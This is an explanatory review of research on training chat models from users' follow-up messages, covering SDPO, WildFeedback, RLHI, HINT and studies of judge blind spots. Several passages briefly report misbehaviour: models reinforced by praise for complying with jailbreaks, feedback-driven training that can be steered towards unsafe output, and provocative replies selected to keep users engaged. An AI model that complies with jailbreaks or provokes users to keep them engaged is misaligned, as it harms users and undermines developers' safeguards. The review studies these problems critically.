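Dividing credit badly among turns can be worse than not dividing it at all. In the ITPO experiments with GRPO, dividing the final score at random made no difference in maths but lowered the medical score by more than four points. Having an LLM judge divide the score helped in maths and writing but lowered the medical score by about three points. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, may have been unable to identify which questions a doctor needed to ask.

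Comparisons between rollouts also become less fair as the conversations diverge. At the first turn, all rollouts in a group share the same history. By the third, one user may be thanking the assistant while another is still explaining what went wrong. *RTPO* (2026) points out that the average over such a group mixes results from different situations, so a turn's advantage partly reflects the situation it started from. A good reply in a bad situation can get a negative advantage because other rollouts were already in a better one. FACA has this weakness because it compares rollouts by turn number, and so does ITPO when used with GRPO.

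An exact comparison would need several replies in every situation the rollouts reach. *MICA* (2026), which trains assistants for emotional support, rejects this as impractical and instead combines two imperfect signals, one for a reply's immediate effect and one for everything that follows.

Considering everything that follows a turn matters because some mistakes show up only later. FACA credits a turn using only the next follow-up. In REFUEL's sample conversation, the simulated user never objected to the wrongly converted room length, so a score based on the user's reactions would have missed the error. Only a check of the final answer could have caught it, and even then the next follow-up would not have helped trace it to the turn where it began.

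## How can a real user's next message become feedback on the reply before it?

FACA's simulated customer labels every message, so the training program can look up how the customer received the last reply. Real users don't add labels, so when Maria's friend answers that it is a retirement party, developers still have to turn that sentence into a judgement of the birthday speech.

One early method was to ask the user for a better reply. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot that continually estimated how satisfied the user was. While the estimate stayed above 0.5, the chatbot saved the user's messages as examples to imitate. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later trained on predicting the user's answer. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were lines the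 chatbot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza", and the rest suggested or described a reply. Training on either the saved messages or the answers improved the chatbot, and training on both improved it most.

Imitating the other person works in small talk because both sides do the same thing. An assistant doesn't need to learn to make requests like a user, so later methods treat the user's message only as evidence about the reply. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2025) observe that people react to failure in much the same ways whatever the task, by rephrasing the request, showing frustration or switching to something else. A model can recognise these signs even when it cannot do the task itself. In their experiment, people instructed a model to solve abstract reasoning problems, and the model trained on the signs it found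 in its past interactions. Its completion rate rose from 31% to 82% over thousands of interactions.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to ordinary chat. It used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. GPT-4 searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs of satisfaction (such as thanks) and dissatisfaction (such as a request for a revision), and about 13% of the conversations contained either. Where a reply had drawn dissatisfaction, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to fit the summary. The new reply became the preferred one in a preference pair and the original became the rejected one. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both replies and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one.

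Training on the GPT-4 pairs raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of Phi 3, a small open model from Microsoft, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Shi and colleagues also tested training without user feedback. They had GPT-4 write two replies to each of 20,000 existing prompts and pick the better one. Training on these pairs brought Phi 3 to 32.5%. Llama 3 did 2 points better with user feedback than without it, and Qwen 2 did about 1 point worse. GPT-4 alone could therefore produce most of the improvement on this benchmark.

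### Scoring every word in hindsight

WildFeedback summarizes the user's message and needs a second reply to compare with the first. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs neither the summary nor the second reply. Language models can often correct a reply once the user has pointed out what is wrong with it, and SDPO uses this ability to score the reply the user complained about.

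SDPO calculates the probability of each token in the reply twice. The first calculation uses the history alone, as when the model wrote the reply. For the second, the program adds the follow-up to the prompt, introduces it as a future user message, and tells the model to let it guide the answer. The model writes nothing new. It only recalculates how probable the tokens of the old reply are, and the change is each token's advantage:

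A(token) = log p(token | history, follow-up, earlier tokens) − log p(token | history, earlier tokens).

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with the follow-up | Advantage |
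|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.34 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |

The comma receives most of the negative advantage because the reply should have ended there. After the comma, "water" is a natural next word even for a model that has the complaint in its prompt. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. GRPO would have given every token in the reply the same advantage.

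The same update can also be described as self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. At any position, the average advantage over all possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its hindsight version. Raising the average advantage therefore moves the policy towards what it would have written had it seen the follow-up in advance.

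SDPO reverses FLR's calculation by measuring how probable the reply is given the follow-up, so it can use whatever the user wrote instead of set phrases.

Maria's speech shows a weakness in this method, though. The friend's correction would rightly give the word "birthday" a strongly negative advantage. But a model with the correction in its prompt already has the occasion and no reason to ask about it, so it would put more probability on a retirement speech and less on a question than the original policy does. Trained on many such conversations, the policy would get better at guessing the most common occasions and ask less often. SWEET-RL's critic had a similar problem with lucky guesses.

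### The link to what the user wants

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that SDPO indirectly maximises a hidden reward r, which stands for how much the user values a reply. It needs two assumptions. One is about users, whose follow-ups o to a reply y after a history x have the probabilities

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × e^(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y).

In words, users tend to write follow-ups that lead to something they value, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other assumption is that the model takes the follow-up into account exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so that p(y | x, o) is proportional to p(y | x) × p(o | x, y). The advantage of the whole reply, averaged over the follow-ups the user might write, then equals

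r(x, y) − log Z(x, y).

Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and present the result as an interpretation. This caution is warranted, because the result supports less than it seems to. Z depends on the reply. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by the same amount whatever the user writes next. Then log Z is higher for A by that amount, the difference cancels, and both replies get the same score.

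The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the paper's own example. A user is likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer and very unlikely to write it after a plain "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint should make the long answer more probable in hindsight, so SDPO would reward it. In practice SDPO penalises the long answer, because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance for writing an answer and not as a clue to what the answer was. The method therefore depends on the model following that instruction. The proof doesn't account for this, so the support for SDPO comes from experiments.

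### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used about 14,000 conversations from the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. These yielded about 50,000 combinations of history, reply and follow-up. ChatGPT models had written the replies, so SDPO was scoring words that the policy might never have produced. The team treats this as an approximation to training on the policy's own replies.

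The table gives scores before and after training. The AlpacaEval score is the length-adjusted win rate. IFEval checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify. One Arena-Hard column covers difficult maths and programming prompts, and the other covers creative writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, difficult | Arena-Hard, creative | MMLU-Pro |
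|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, while the two Olmo models barely changed on most of them. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, made by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval (8.2 points) but did worse on difficult prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that SDPO works best when the model can reliably interpret follow-ups, and they expect smaller gains from weaker models. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval gain does not fit that explanation very well.

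The models were not simply copying ChatGPT. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the same replies lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The selection of conversations also mattered. With 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval instead of 51.9, and its score on difficult prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Researchers disagree about how much of what users write is signal rather than noise, and these experiments can't settle the question because they include no run with the follow-ups shuffled or removed. All five tests also consist of single requests, so they don't measure replies late in a conversation, although that is where the training data came from.

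### Adapting to one user

The same update can run while a person is using the model. To test this, the team simulated users with fixed tastes. Qwen3-8B played someone who likes concise, casual summaries that a beginner can follow, and responded briefly to each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, it won over 95%. Training worked at least as well as describing the user's taste to the original model in its prompt. In another run, the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

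Another experiment used a wider range of requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user and Qwen3-8B as the assistant. The user introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each. One was a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question." Qwen3-8B learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones.

These simulated users were instructed to comment only on how well the reply matches their profile, so every message contains the feedback the model needs. The model that played the user also judged the results, and it was instructed to ignore factual correctness. The experiments therefore show that SDPO can pick up a style quickly from clear comments, but they don't show whether the summaries stayed accurate or how fast the model would adapt to someone who seldom comments on style. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that SDPO cannot tell well-meant feedback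 from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Follow-ups that have nothing to do with the reply

Many real follow-ups are not about the previous reply. To see how SDPO handles them, the team calculated each token's advantage in a set of example interactions. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got large negative advantages. But the advantages were close to zero throughout when a user responded to an email draft by asking for 27 × 4, so the policy would hardly have changed.

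This is reassuring, but it comes from hand-picked examples rather than a count over real data. There is also a small bias in the other direction, because a change of subject sometimes produced weakly positive advantages, especially on tokens the model had been unsure about. The method thus treats a change of subject as neutral or as mild approval. Some users move on because they are satisfied, but others have given up or haven't noticed a mistake.

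### What people write after a reply

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how often follow-ups contain feedback. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, which by then held over a million conversations. First messages made up 27% of the total. Leaving those out, the follow-ups divide like this:

| Kind of follow-up | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
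| New request | 55% | "write a long poem about AI", after a greeting |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 36% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 7% | "give me 20 more" |
| Praise | 2% | "Thank you" |

Praise is rare because satisfied users often leave without saying so. After the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback in 83% of their messages, which would make long conversations an especially rich source of feedback.

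The figures probably overstate how often users are correcting the assistant. GPT-4o's instructions included the user's first request and current message but not the assistant's reply, so it could not check whether the user was objecting to anything in that reply. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an imagined world, then asks how the social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it reveals a perspective that the user values, but a user who was happy with the first answer could equally have asked it. WildFeedback, which uses a stricter definition, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about one conversation in eight.

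### Rewriting the reply to fit the follow-up

Jin and colleagues built two training methods on these data, together called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). Both use a persona, a list of up to five points about how a user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes the persona from that user's past messages.

The first method, user-guided rewrites, applies when the follow-up contains feedback. The model revises its earlier reply to address the follow-up, without mentioning the feedback or making the reply much longer. DPO then trains on the revision and the original as a preference pair, with the persona in the prompt. In Maria's case the revision would again be a retirement speech, so this method has the same difficulty with missing facts as SDPO.

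The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests without a useful follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each request, and a reward model scores them with the persona as part of its input. The best and worst replies form a preference pair, as in FLR.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations from 1,268 users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies between them. This brings back the counterfactual problem. The user who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, but in the training data the complaint follows Llama's essay, which may have a different fault or none.

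A filter removes some of the damage by discarding any revision that the reward model scores below the original. It also discards pairs in which the rejected reply is very short or very poor, or in which the two scores are far apart. User feedback helped little without this filter in the ablation, where user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the team's own test with it and only 2.5 without it.

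That test uses conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compares each model's reply with the one ChatGPT originally gave, and judges which fits the persona better, which follows the request better, and which the user would prefer overall. The win rates, in per cent and without a persona in the model's prompt, were:

| Training | Fits the persona | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
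| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| New replies written without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without a persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

The second row shows how much the model gained when it wrote a fresh reply without seeing the old one or the user's comment. That gain accounts for 13.8 of the 19.5 points that user-guided rewrites added overall. The remaining 5.7 points are the best estimate of what the feedback contributed. The persona helped the reward model mainly with personal fit, where it added 8.3 points. Also putting the persona in the prompt at test time raised the overall score of user-guided rewrites to 54.9 but slightly lowered the score for following the request.

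On AlpacaEval, which has no user history, the persona made almost no difference (77.9% with it, 77.0% without it). User-guided rewrites reached 35.2% there, only slightly more than the 34.7% for replies written without feedback.

Variety among the users also helped. A model trained on feedback from all 1,268 users did better than one trained on a similar amount from only ten. Users want different kinds of replies. In a sample of 5,000, half preferred long, informative replies and 36% preferred concise ones.

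Ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama on 50 randomly chosen turns each. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. With about 500 judgements, the preference is clear, but the participants were rating replies to other people's requests. The comparison also left out the models trained without feedback or personas, so it doesn't show how much either contributed to the preference.

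Jin and colleagues also tried user-guided rewrites on maths, where no public set of real conversations exists. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the mistakes, and simulated a user who points out, for example, that step 3 seems to contain an error. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users never give the right answer, but they always locate the first mistake correctly, which most people asking for help with maths could not do.

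### What form should the feedback take?

Pointing to the faulty step may be more useful than supplying a correct solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared the two in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 difficult maths problems with self-distillation, which makes the same kind of token-by-token comparison as SDPO, and varied only the extra information in the second prompt. This was either a reference solution or a critique in which a larger model, QwQ-32B, copied the student's correct steps and replaced the first wrong one.

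On 30 test problems with twelve attempts each, the model trained with critiques got 35.8% of the answers right, compared with 30.6% for the model trained with reference solutions and 19.7% for the one trained with GRPO. The size of the lead over reference solutions is uncertain because it amounts to only about 19 answers out of 360, and the team used the same test problems to pick the best checkpoint of each run. The critic also saw the reference solution, so its critiques supplement that information rather than replace it.

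The token advantages make the result more convincing. A reference solution usually differs from the student's attempt in approach and wording. With such a solution in the prompt, almost every token of the attempt became less probable, even when the attempt was entirely correct, so training penalized the student's phrasing. With a critique in the prompt, the correct steps got positive advantages, and negative advantages clustered after the mistake.

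Small changes to the critique broke this pattern. The tokens of a step became less probable when the critique declared the step correct without repeating it, and a wrong step became more probable when the critique quoted it before correcting it. Kara and Ersoy attribute both effects to language models' tendency to copy text already in the prompt.

For chat, this suggests that a model trained with SDPO will learn different things from different follow-ups. "Too formal" lets the model keep everything else in its reply. A user who pastes in their own finished version supplies something closer to a reference solution, so training may push the model towards that person's wording throughout. SDPO at least avoids the copying problem on the model's side, because its second prompt contains the follow-up but not the reply being assessed. None of these studies tested the comparison on conversations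 with users.

### Feedback that covers several turns

A user's follow-up comes right after one reply, but the problem it points to may have started earlier in the conversation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in software agents that call tools over many turns, in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*. Their method is called HINT, though an earlier version of the paper used the name HERO.

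They first tried the obvious extension of self-distillation, showing the teacher a complete successful example of the same task at every turn, but training this way made the agent worse than before. They then replaced the example with short diagnoses. After each rollout, the model reads the whole record and its outcome and writes a brief comment on each turn. When it rescores a turn, the prompt contains that turn's comment, the immediate response to the action and the final outcome, but no later actions.

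The table gives Qwen3-4B's percentage success rates on two benchmarks. In the retail tasks, the agent serves a simulated customer, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

| Training | Retail | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Self-distillation with a complete successful example | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Self-distillation with the immediate response only | 30.4 | 37.5 |
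| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| Self-distillation with diagnoses (HINT) | 34.9 | 68.8 |

Liu and colleagues explain the decline much as Kara and Ersoy explain theirs: when the teacher is given a full example, it rewards actions that match the example, even where the student's situation called for something else. The results for the complete example and the immediate response come from single training runs, but the decline recurs on every benchmark and at both model sizes, including 30 billion parameters. HINT's lead over GRPO on the retail tasks is small, but HINT needed only one rollout per task instead of eight and about half the computing time.

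Adding a diagnosis to the teacher's prompt can change which part of a failed turn it corrects. In one turn, the agent needed the customer's name, made one up instead of asking, and looked it up. The system answered only that it could not find the user. Given that response, the teacher corrected the made-up name, but with the diagnosis it corrected the decision to use the lookup tool at that point. Across all turns where the agent had chosen the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the correction that fell on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

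This could also help with Maria's speech. The friend's follow-up contains the fact the assistant was missing, but a diagnosis such as "the assistant should have asked about the occasion" leaves it out, so a teacher that reads the diagnosis will favour a reply that asks. A diagnosis could also trace the friend's later objection to the golf jokes back to the assistant's guessing two messages earlier.

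One member of the team checked 75 of the model's diagnoses and found 59% correct, 9% partly correct, and the rest wrong or useless. Some blamed the latest turn for an earlier mistake, and others relied on information that only came out afterwards, which they were meant to exclude. A wrong diagnosis does limited harm, because the policy never imitates it directly. When the team instead trained the agent to imitate the corrected actions that came with the diagnoses, success on the retail tasks was 29.1%. All of these results come from tasks where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. In an open-ended conversation, the model would have to diagnose each turn without knowing for certain how the conversation had turned out.

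### Do stored personas go stale?

RLHI's personas can also become outdated, because they list a user's past preferences and the user may have changed since. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models notice such changes. In its opening example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but she never says so. An assistant that relies on her old statements will keep responding with Socratic questions.

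To find out how common such changes are, the team followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, at least two of the six ratings had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Most events changed preferences little, but a persona would probably need some revision over several months.

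The benchmark itself uses simulated users with six months of conversation each. Each question offers five replies that serve different preferences. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies serves the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the team kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversation history.

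Outdated preferences explain part of the failure but not most of it. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models answered wrongly on a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

In a smaller test that isolates the problem better, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions about changed preferences. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference once the user had stated it, but they did not infer it from the event behind the change. This inference is usually possible, since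 a majority of three human annotators, given the old preference and the conversation about the event, picked the intended new preference on 87% of a sample of questions.

The two models did worse when they first wrote notes on the relevant conversations and then answered from those notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, even though they had been told to record changed preferences. HorizonBench did not test RLHI's personas, and these notes are the closest thing to them in the study. Searching the history for the most relevant messages didn't help either, because people writing about a new job, for example, rarely mention how they would like questions answered.

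A user's follow-up message can correct an outdated persona if it comments on the reply. In SDPO's experiment with flipped preferences, the simulated user reacted to the old style immediately, and the model changed its style. The users in HorizonBench instead mention a new job and leave the assistant to infer how their preferences have changed.

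## Do users' reactions tell a model anything it could not find out alone?

With both WildFeedback and user-guided rewrites, a model that never saw the follow-up achieved most of the measured gain. Maria's friend clearly knows something the assistant does not, but many users point out a bug or a missing step that a capable model might have noticed by rereading its own reply. Researchers disagree about whether most follow-ups are of this second kind. If they are, developers could rely on self-feedback instead of users.

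### Early evidence from chatbot users

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied 3.1 million messages people sent to BlenderBot, a small-talk chatbot Meta had put online. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a chatbot message, write a long reply, or sound joyful. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible messages, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. The team also tried to train a classifier to predict the number of later turns, but could not.

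Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original chatbot's. Messages picked to draw at least 20 words from the user won 12 percentage points more comparisons than they lost, and messages picked to draw joy won 9.5 points more. Messages picked because the chatbot assigned them the highest probability won only 3 points more, which could be chance. The users' reactions therefore contained information that the model's own probabilities did not.

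The model learned different things from different reactions. Messages picked to get any reply were no better than the original ones, and 24.5% of them were controversial, compared with 17% of the originals. A provocation can keep a user replying as well as a good question can. Aiming for joy lowered the controversial share to 8.5%, half the original share.

These signals ignore most of what the user wrote. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for explicit comments instead and sorted them into five categories. They read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 models, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them:

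| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

An open model, Mixtral-8x7B, then searched the whole collection for such comments. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found 58% of the feedback, and only 43% of the passages it marked were correct. The team still trained Mistral 7B on replies that users seemed to have praised, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in 78% of comparisons.

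That result is weaker evidence for the value of feedback than it seems. The untrained model had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave 75%, so choosing conversations by praise added 3 points. Adding replies that users had objected to, as examples of what to avoid, raised the figure to 79%.

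### How often later messages contain feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They conclude that more than half of users' later messages contain feedback. The proportion was higher in WildChat, where they found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

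The true share of messages that contain feedback is hard to estimate. The LMSYS sample overstates it because it includes only conversations in which Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback. The study's detection scores for the same labelled set also conflict with its counts. The published scores for a model that sorted the messages into praise, complaints and neither are only possible if about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback.

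The detection scores are poor. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When given three-message excerpts instead of whole conversations, it found 69%. A program that learns from chat logs at scale has to use a detector like this, so it misses much of the feedback and treats some ordinary requests as complaints.

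In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising a model for going along with a request it should have refused. Many in the LMSYS data were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, and the praise encouraged it to continue. A method that reinforces praised replies would reinforce these replies too, so the team concentrated on complaints.

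### A rewrite against a fresh answer

To find out what the content of a complaint adds, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests whose original replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice. It wrote a fresh answer from the request alone and a rewrite from the request, the original reply and the complaint. A reward model then scored both.

The rewrite won 19% of the LMSYS comparisons when the reward model received only the request, and 48% when it also received the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%.

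Whether the scorer sees the complaint matters because a complaint often adds a requirement, and a rewrite that meets it has no advantage when judged against the request alone. The large rise in the win rate therefore shows that the rewrites did use the complaints. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the fresh answers without knowing what the user had objected to, and even a scorer that could see the complaint rated them at least as highly as the rewrites.

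One possible reason is that the rewrites started from a poor draft. More than half of the original LMSYS replies came from Vicuna-13B, a weak model from 2023, and a rewrite may keep flaws that a fresh answer avoids. A third version, written from the request and the complaint but without the old reply, would have separated the two effects. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) suggests this would often work, because many follow-ups are concrete enough to answer from the user's messages alone. Replies written without the assistant's earlier messages won about 40% of comparisons with Qwen3-4B and 30% with GPT-5.2.

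Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 of these new replies at a time. They tested them on the 80 short tasks of MT-Bench and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users:

| Training conversations and model | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, rewrites | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna 7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
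| LMSYS, Mistral 7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Rewrites helped in three of the four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Complaints were not much use for choosing training examples either, since on WildBench fresh answers to random requests scored at least as well as fresh answers to requests that had led to complaints.

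Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to infer what users leave unstated follows them less closely. This is plausible because training on rewrites, like SDPO, can teach a model to guess at missing facts.

### Errors planted on purpose

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but the scorers fail to detect this. To know what was wrong with each answer, they planted the errors themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive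 users loses its condition and deletes every user. Annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and found 92% clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short comment for each error, in the style of a user explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the damaged answers, once with the comments and once without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

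The team did the same with 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a collection of open conversation datasets. The last two columns of the table cover only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the one without it did not. In those cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

| Data and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Cases fixed only with feedback | Judge chose the corrected answer |
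|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54.0% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, another passage of the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9%.)

Feedback helped both models on both kinds of data, but it helped Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, less because it found most of the planted errors by itself. Part of the benefit comes from learning that there is an error. Qwen3-8B corrected 65.9% of the answers when the comment named the problem without giving the fix, and 59.5% when the comment was just "Wrong." or similar. This is encouraging for real conversations, where, according to *Feedback by Design* (2026), detailed feedback is scarce and most usable feedback comes from short retries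 and terse follow-ups. But every answer in this experiment contained a planted error, so the results don't show how many correct answers a model would spoil if a mistaken user told it they were wrong.

### Why judges overlook corrections

The main reply to Liu and colleagues is in the last column of the table. With real complaints and Gemini 3 Flash as the reviser, the judge chose the uncorrected answer in 62.8% of the cases where only the other answer had fixed the problem. Anyone relying on such a judge would conclude that feedback makes answers worse.

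Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute part of this to style. A model that revises an answer without being told what is wrong tends to improve the tone and formatting, which the judge seems to reward, while a model that is told the error focuses more on content.

To try to combine the two, the team took answers that Gemini 3 Flash had polished but not corrected and revised them again, with or without the feedback. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it just 34.2% of the time.

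The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. When the judge compared o3's original answers with the damaged versions, it chose the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. It can evidently detect most of the 205 errors when the two answers are otherwise the same, but it often misses them when the answers also differ in wording and layout.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose a second explanation, that a model judges worst where it could not have improved the answer alone. This is hard to test on a model's own revisions, because neither is clearly the right choice when both have fixed the error. The team therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's 574 pairs of revisions, in which exactly one revision is correct. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct revision in 87.7% of the pairs where it had fixed the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% of those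 where it had needed the feedback.

The pattern also appears when a model judges its own revisions. Qwen3-8B chose the corrected answer in 67.6% of its 574 pairs, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash's 205 pairs, the two Gemini models scored about equally badly, at 54.4% and 54.6%. A stronger judge therefore helps only if it can detect what the weaker model missed.

The link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to judge other answers to it may be weaker than it appears. In an earlier study, *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models answered questions and also marked other models' answers to them. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 out of 100 as a judge on questions it could answer and 32.7 on those it could not. Much of this gap arises because judges call too many answers correct, and more of the answers to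 hard questions are wrong.

After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the marked answer was correct, the remaining correlation between answering a question and judging it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and dataset, and never above 0.5. Their explanation can't account for the gap between 87.7% and 72.2%, because every pair in that comparison contains one corrected and one uncorrected answer. But some errors are harder to see, which would lower a model's success at both revising and judging. The blind spot is real in that the two failures tend to occur together, though neither study shows that one causes the other.

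### How far the two sides disagree

The tests with planted errors show that a comment from someone who knows what is wrong helps even a strong model fix mistakes it misses on its own. It is less clear how far this holds for what real users write.

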